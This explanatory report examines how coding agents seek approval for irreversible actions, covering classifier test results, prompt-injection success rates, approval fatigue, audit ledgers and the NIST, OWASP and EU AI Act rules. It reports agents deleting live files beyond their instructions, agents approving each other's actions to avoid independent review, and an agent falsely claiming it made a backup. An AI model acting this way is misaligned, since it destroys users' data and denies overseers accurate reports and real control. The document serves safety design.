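In an auto-mode terminal session, Claude Code's prompt for deleting a critical folder shows a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if the countdown runs out. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking. It also refuses an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict. Codex blocks an action if the reviewer fails or takes too long, but it tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action was unsafe.

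An agent should treat an unanswered approval prompt as a refusal when the action is irreversible, because the user can usually run a refused deletion later. As a result, a user who leaves an agent working overnight may find the job half done.

### Planning as a mode

None of these approval features has a separate planner. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent that will do the work also reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes the plan. Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Approval ends plan mode, and the user chooses whether the agent then works in auto mode or needs manual approval for each edit.

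In Claude Code, the approved plan doesn't limit what the agent does next. Terraform carries out only the changes in a saved plan, whereas Claude Code checks each later action against its usual permissions. If the agent adds a deletion halfway through, the classifier or the user must still allow it, but Claude Code doesn't compare it with the plan. Claude Code normally blocks edits during planning, but if the user started a terminal session with the option to bypass permissions, it only tells the agent not to edit.

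A design from Google ties approval more closely to execution. The only detailed account is second-hand, in *Plan-Validate-Execute Pattern*, which summarises Nicolas Lidzborski's March 2026 talk about Google Workspace, the company's email and document service. For actions such as sending, deleting or sharing, the agent writes a structured plan that names the action, its target and its arguments. Fixed code compares the plan with the user's request and a policy, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The executor can use only the arguments in the approved plan.

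Under this design, the approval prompt shows the actual recipient of an email, not a model's description of what it is about to do. But Lidzborski expects people to check carefully at first and then become "approval bots". The summary gives no figures on how often that happens.

### How carefully people read the prompts

Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in early 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users approved prompts without reading them. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a careful user would also approve 97% of them.

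Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer without running the command.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how the two compared on each command, which gives the full breakdown:

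| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the tired testers had also reviewed everything that auto mode's classifier allowed, they would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may simply have been those who clicked fastest.

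The testers also had less to lose than a programmer working on her own project, so 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for people protecting their own files. Participants in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* did much better, refusing nearly half of the unsafe requests even with an ordinary prompt.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run almost anything.

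Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown. They may read plans more carefully than commands, but they can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the figure doesn't show how often they notice a dangerous step.

### What the classifiers miss

The classifier in auto mode works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage considers the same information again, this time with written reasoning. Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions:

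| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage reduced mistaken blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The 17% rate matters most for irreversible actions, because it comes from real cases in which an agent tried to help and went too far. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

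In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. A better list of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this kind of error. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

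The later result of 89% doesn't show that the classifier improved, because the commands in the testers' study were meant to look clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than an overeager clean-up.

OpenAI reports similar figures. In tests with invented cases, the Codex reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted, including irreversible operations. It also refused 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code or steal data. That rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that tried to delete or tamper with data, though they say most of the cases it missed were not very serious. The reviewer judges only actions that leave the sandbox, so these figures don't cover deletions inside the workspace.

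A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows how much the underlying model matters. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with permissions bypassed, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon afterwards, so the Codex results may no longer hold.

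Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions.

### Many prompts or few

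Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the choice with a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three actions needed a person.

Someone who has to answer 720 prompts, nearly all harmless, will probably stop reading them. If a classifier cuts that number to three, the user has time to think about each one but never sees the dangerous actions the classifier approved by mistake. Based on the published figures, a typical user is better off with the classifier. Anthropic says that a person who carefully reviews every action may be worse off with it, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

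The two methods can work together. Claude Code's "ask" rules force a prompt even in auto mode, so a team could let the classifier handle routine work and add rules for a few operations, such as deleting a volume or applying a Terraform plan. Users would see these prompts rarely enough to read them. Hermes makes a similar exception for recursive deletes. It can search a user's past approvals and suggest commands to allow permanently, but it never suggests a recursive delete, no matter how often the user has approved it.

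### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer's Claude Code agent deleted his live files through Windows junctions. He had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. TechRadar reports that he told the agent to make copies, test the repairs on those and leave the originals alone. The first ten repairs went well. The eleventh involved replacing an old test copy, and the agent wrote its own script to remove it.

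According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the Python script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, a common kind of pointer to another folder. The safeguard didn't cover Windows junctions, which are a different kind. The script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds.

The whole account comes from one Reddit post, which has since been deleted. The 103-second figure comes from logs the developer posted himself. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* has "allegedly" in its headline, but the site's second article, two days later, omitted the word and cited no new evidence. The details are consistent and the mistake is technically plausible, but no independent source has confirmed the account.

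The permission mode is also unknown, as is whether a prompt appeared. Since 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans had started in auto mode by default, but on Windows only in recent versions of the program. The developer could just as well have been approving commands by hand or bypassing the checks.

A prompt might not have helped. In manual mode, the developer would have decided whether to run a script that removed an old test copy, which was part of the job. To refuse, he would have had to read the code and know that Python treats junctions and symbolic links differently. If he had earlier allowed all Python commands, he would not have seen a prompt.

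The classifier would have had a similar problem. Anthropic designed it to examine the contents of a script the agent has just written, and it might have blocked this one for deleting files that existed before the session. But the script would have looked like a careful way to do what the user wanted. A directory listing could have revealed the junctions, but the classifier doesn't receive command output.

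A sandbox that let the agent write only to the test copy would have been a better defence, because the live files were elsewhere on the disk. Recovery would also have been easier if the script hadn't been able to write to the project's `.git` folder, which Codex protects by default. Claude Code has an undo feature, but Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that it covers only changes made with its own file editor, not files that a shell command deletes.

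## Records of who planned, approved and ran a command

Nobody has established whether the developer who lost 48,218 files in September 2026 approved the script that deleted them. An investigator could find this out from an audit record, which stores what the agent proposed, who decided whether to run it, and what ran. With that record, the investigator could also tell whether the fault lay in the plan, the approval or the execution.

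The timing of each entry matters. After the PocketOS deletion, the main account of the agent's intention was the text it generated when Crane demanded an explanation. An entry written before the deletion would have recorded the agent's stated purpose before anyone knew the outcome, though it wouldn't have revealed the model's reasons either.

### The record of one deletion

Dana, an imaginary developer, asks an agent to free some space on the shop server. She approves clearing the build cache, but by the time the executor runs the command, `$CACHE_DIR` has lost its value. The record might look like this:

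| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Free some space on the shop server", Dana, 10:58 | Surrounding program |
| Planner | Model name and version | Surrounding program |
| Plan step | Clear the build cache | Planner |
| Proposed command | `rm -rf "/srv/shop/$CACHE_DIR"` | Planner |
| Target at approval | `/srv/shop/build/cache` | Gate |
| Rule applied | Ask before a recursive delete; digest of the policy file | Gate |
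| Text shown to Dana | "Delete /srv/shop/build/cache (2,310 files)?" | Gate |
| Decision | Approved once, Dana, 11:04 | Gate |
| Command as run | `rm -rf "/srv/shop/"`, 12:07 | Executor |
| Result | Success, 14,872 files deleted | Executor |
| Review | Target differs from the approved one | Auditor |

The plan was sound and Dana approved the right folder, so the mistake was in the execution. If the prompt had shown `/srv/shop` and she had approved it, the approval would have been wrong. If the plan step had been to delete the source code, the planner would have made the first mistake. An investigator can tell these cases apart only because the record contains both the target Dana approved and the command that ran. A log with only the proposed command would look the same whether the agent had cleared the cache or erased the project.

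The digest of the policy file shows which rules were in force. Jing stores digests of the gate's code and its policy where the agent can't change them. The model's version belongs in the record because a provider can change a hosted model without notice. Under industry guidance that Jing cites, the record would also include the sensitivity of the data, which in Dana's case would show whether the folder held customer records.

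A ledger that records commands exactly can store passwords. The PocketOS agent had to send Railway a token with its request, so a ledger that copied the whole request would have stored a working credential. The gate can store the token's identifier instead. The ledger also needs to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. If Dana's team had kept it in `/srv/shop/logs`, the faulty command would have erased it along with the project.

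### Lost records in a shared ledger

Jing's ledger is a text file with one entry per line, and the system adds new entries at the end. Each completed action should have four kinds of entry: the gate's verdict, the execution, a receipt and a close-out. When actions ran one at a time, the three most complete versions of the system recorded all four every time.

Several agents on one machine may write to the ledger at once, however, and Jing found that entries then disappeared. The last column below estimates how many actions would still have all four entries, assuming that each entry is equally likely to vanish and that losses are independent:

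| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost | Estimated actions with all four entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 67% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 37% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 22% |

With two writers, for example, the estimate is (1 − 0.0966)⁴ ≈ 0.67. If losses cluster on the same actions, more actions would keep a full record. Even so, a ledger that loses a third of its entries is little help in finding out who approved a particular deletion.

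The test also left 12 torn lines that the ledger's reader could not interpret. The software skipped such lines without warning, so a damaged ledger could look complete. Jing concludes that a separate health check has to count them.

The remedy was a lock that lets only one process write at a time. The system also began writing each entry in a single operation and waiting for the operating system to save it to disk. With these changes, Jing found no losses with one, two, four or eight writers in five repetitions of each test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

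Lost entries could weaken the gate as well as the audit. The system checks the ledger to see whether an agent has already used an approval. If the entry marking it as used were lost, the approval would presumably look unused, and the agent could run the same deletion again.

These searches become slower as the ledger grows. At 50,000 lines, finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest entry took 676. After Jing changed the software to read from the end of the file, these times fell to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce 50,000 lines in a month or two, so the ledger needs to be indexed or split into smaller files. Deleting old entries would also speed up the searches, but it would destroy the history the ledger is meant to keep.

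A common protection against tampering is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so later editing or removing an entry breaks the chain. However, a hash chain can't reveal an action that was never recorded in the ledger. If an agent bypasses the gate and sends a deletion request directly to a cloud provider, the provider's log might be the only record of it.

### Comparing the plan with the trace

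A record of an agent's plan and actions is more useful if the two are compared. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer between agents and their tools that does this automatically. The layer stores a trace of every tool call, with its arguments, time and result. After the run, a component called the Plan–Trace Aligner compares the trace with the agent's stated plan and reports missing, extra and reordered steps.

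The aligner also looks for actions that the agent claims to have taken but that do not appear in the trace. An agent might report that it backed up a database before dropping the old tables, but the trace contains only the drop. Without the comparison, the team might not discover that there was no backup until it needed one. The layer signs the trace with a key that the agent cannot read, so the agent cannot forge an entry to support its claim.

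Zou and colleagues say this comparison detects unplanned actions but doesn't prevent them, so it would reveal an unplanned deletion only after the data was gone. Other parts of their design are meant to block actions beforehand. One is a list of permitted files and network addresses, which the operating system enforces on each tool and every process the tool starts.

The AgentKernel paper reports no test of the aligner and says that measurements of the whole system under realistic conditions are still to come. It rates AgentKernel as the only one of seven systems with full plan–trace comparison, but these ratings are the authors' own, and a rating of a design doesn't show how often the aligner would be right.

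The experiments by Oota and colleagues suggest that an aligner applying their criterion would flag between 32% and 88% of runs, depending on the model and the test set, and more if it also counted extra steps. Most of those departures from the plan would probably be harmless, and an auditor who received that many reports might soon stop reading them. Matching plain-language steps to actions also requires judgement, as disagreements between the study's human judges showed. Structured plans would make the comparison more reliable.

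The aligner could still miss the build-cache accident, because the plan step "Clear the build cache" seems to match the argument sent to the shell, `rm -rf "/srv/shop/$CACHE_DIR"`. To find the error, the aligner would need a trace that included the path after the shell filled in the variable, or a list of the deleted files.

### Approvals without an independent decision

An approval in the record may not represent independent judgement. According to an analysis that Jing quotes, people cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can "by routing through each other". If the planner starts a second agent to review the deletion, the record will contain two names, but both agents may run on the same model, read the same context and use Dana's credentials.

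An automated reviewer with a different model and its own access to the file system might notice that a command targets the whole project. But the record should show whether a person, a model or fixed code approved the action, and who started any agent involved. Otherwise, readers could easily mistake an entry such as "approved by reviewer-2" for a colleague's decision.

AgentKernel has a rule that would help. When one agent starts another, the new agent's permissions, S_child, must all be among those of the agent that started it:

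S_child ⊆ S_parent

If the planner doesn't have permission to approve deletions, it cannot create a helper that does. This rule wouldn't stop two agents that both have the permission from approving each other's requests.

The names in these records may also be unreliable. Zou and colleagues note that most frameworks identify an agent by a name or key stored in its own configuration, where the agent's code can read it, so an attacker who takes over the agent can also take its identity. AgentKernel keeps the key outside the agent and signs on its behalf. The signature then shows which agent acted, but not whether its instructions came from Dana or from text hidden in a file.

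When a request in Jing's system times out before anyone decides on it, the ledger attributes the denial to no individual. That is accurate, but if the disk then fills up and the shop goes offline, the record will contain no decision by a person. The ledger should distinguish a timeout from a refusal and list the people the gate sent the request to, so that the team can check whether any of them were on holiday.

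Standing permissions create a similar gap. If a user once clicked "don't ask again" for a kind of command, a deletion today may run under a choice made months ago. A useful log entry would include the rule that allowed the command, who set it and when.

Even when Dana does answer, the record shows only that someone using her account clicked "approve". Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, so a click is weak evidence that the person understood it. Saving the exact text of the prompt helps an investigator judge whether a careful reader could have noticed the danger. The time between the prompt and the click may also help a little. If Dana approved after one second, she probably didn't read the prompt. A five-minute delay doesn't show that she did, because she may have been doing something else.

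### What NIST, OWASP and the EU AI Act require

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of safeguards from NIST, the US standards agency. Two of its controls, AC-5 and AU-9, are directly relevant to gates and ledgers, and the August 2025 update did not change the requirements of either.

AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and to set access permissions to match. NIST explains that the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. For an agent system, this suggests that whoever can edit the gate's rules should not be able to edit its ledger. Because the requirement concerns the duties of individuals, running the planner and the executor as separate programs under one administrator might not satisfy it.

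AU-9 requires an organisation to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated people when it detects any of these. The catalogue also lists stricter additions:

- Storing the records on a physically separate system, which would have preserved Dana's record even if the command had wiped the server.
- Writing them to media that nobody can overwrite.
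- Requiring two people to authorise the deletion of audit records, which is itself a gate on an irreversible action.

AU-9 is about unauthorised changes, so it doesn't clearly cover entries lost when two legitimate processes write at once. These conflicts could erase nearly a third of a team's ledger even if it were protected from every intruder.

A related control, AU-10, comes closer to requiring a record of who made a decision. It requires evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a specified action, and NIST lists approving information as an example. One addition to the control requires the system to keep the reviewer's identity with the information the reviewer released. NIST says that when the review is automated, this ensures that only approved review functions are used. A team using a model to approve commands could similarly record which reviewer and version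 gave each verdict.

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a community-written catalogue of testable requirements for AI systems. Control C9.5.3, as Jing summarises it, requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce access decisions about an agent's actions. A prompt instruction to ask before deleting anything would fail this requirement, and Jing's rule-based gate would appear to meet it. Claude Code's auto mode is less clear, because a second model makes the decision and ordinary code enforces it. Whether it complies depends on whether "the model" means any model or only the agent's own.

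The EU AI Act is binding law, but its logging duty applies only to high-risk AI systems. Article 12, again in Jing's summary, requires these systems to support automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. This legal category includes AI used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can erase a server. An agent that clears a build cache would normally be outside Article 12, while one built into a recruitment system might be covered.

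The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 12 also covers logging but not approval, so a system could record every deletion without having asked anyone to approve it.

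### Traceability and legal liability

None of these provisions settles who must pay for a loss. Dana's record shows that she approved deleting one folder and the executor deleted another. Whether her employer, the maker of the coding tool or the company behind the model is liable still depends on their contracts, the applicable law and whether a court thinks each of them took reasonable care.

The record could still matter a great deal in such a dispute. If the prompt showed the correct path, Dana would be hard to blame for the deletion. If it showed only the unexpanded variable, her lawyer could argue that nobody could have given informed approval, though the other side might reply that she should have asked for the path.

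A complete record of the PocketOS incident could have shown whether Cursor was in Plan Mode, which approval setting was active and where the agent found the token. Crane and Railway could still have disagreed about who was at fault, even if they accepted these facts.
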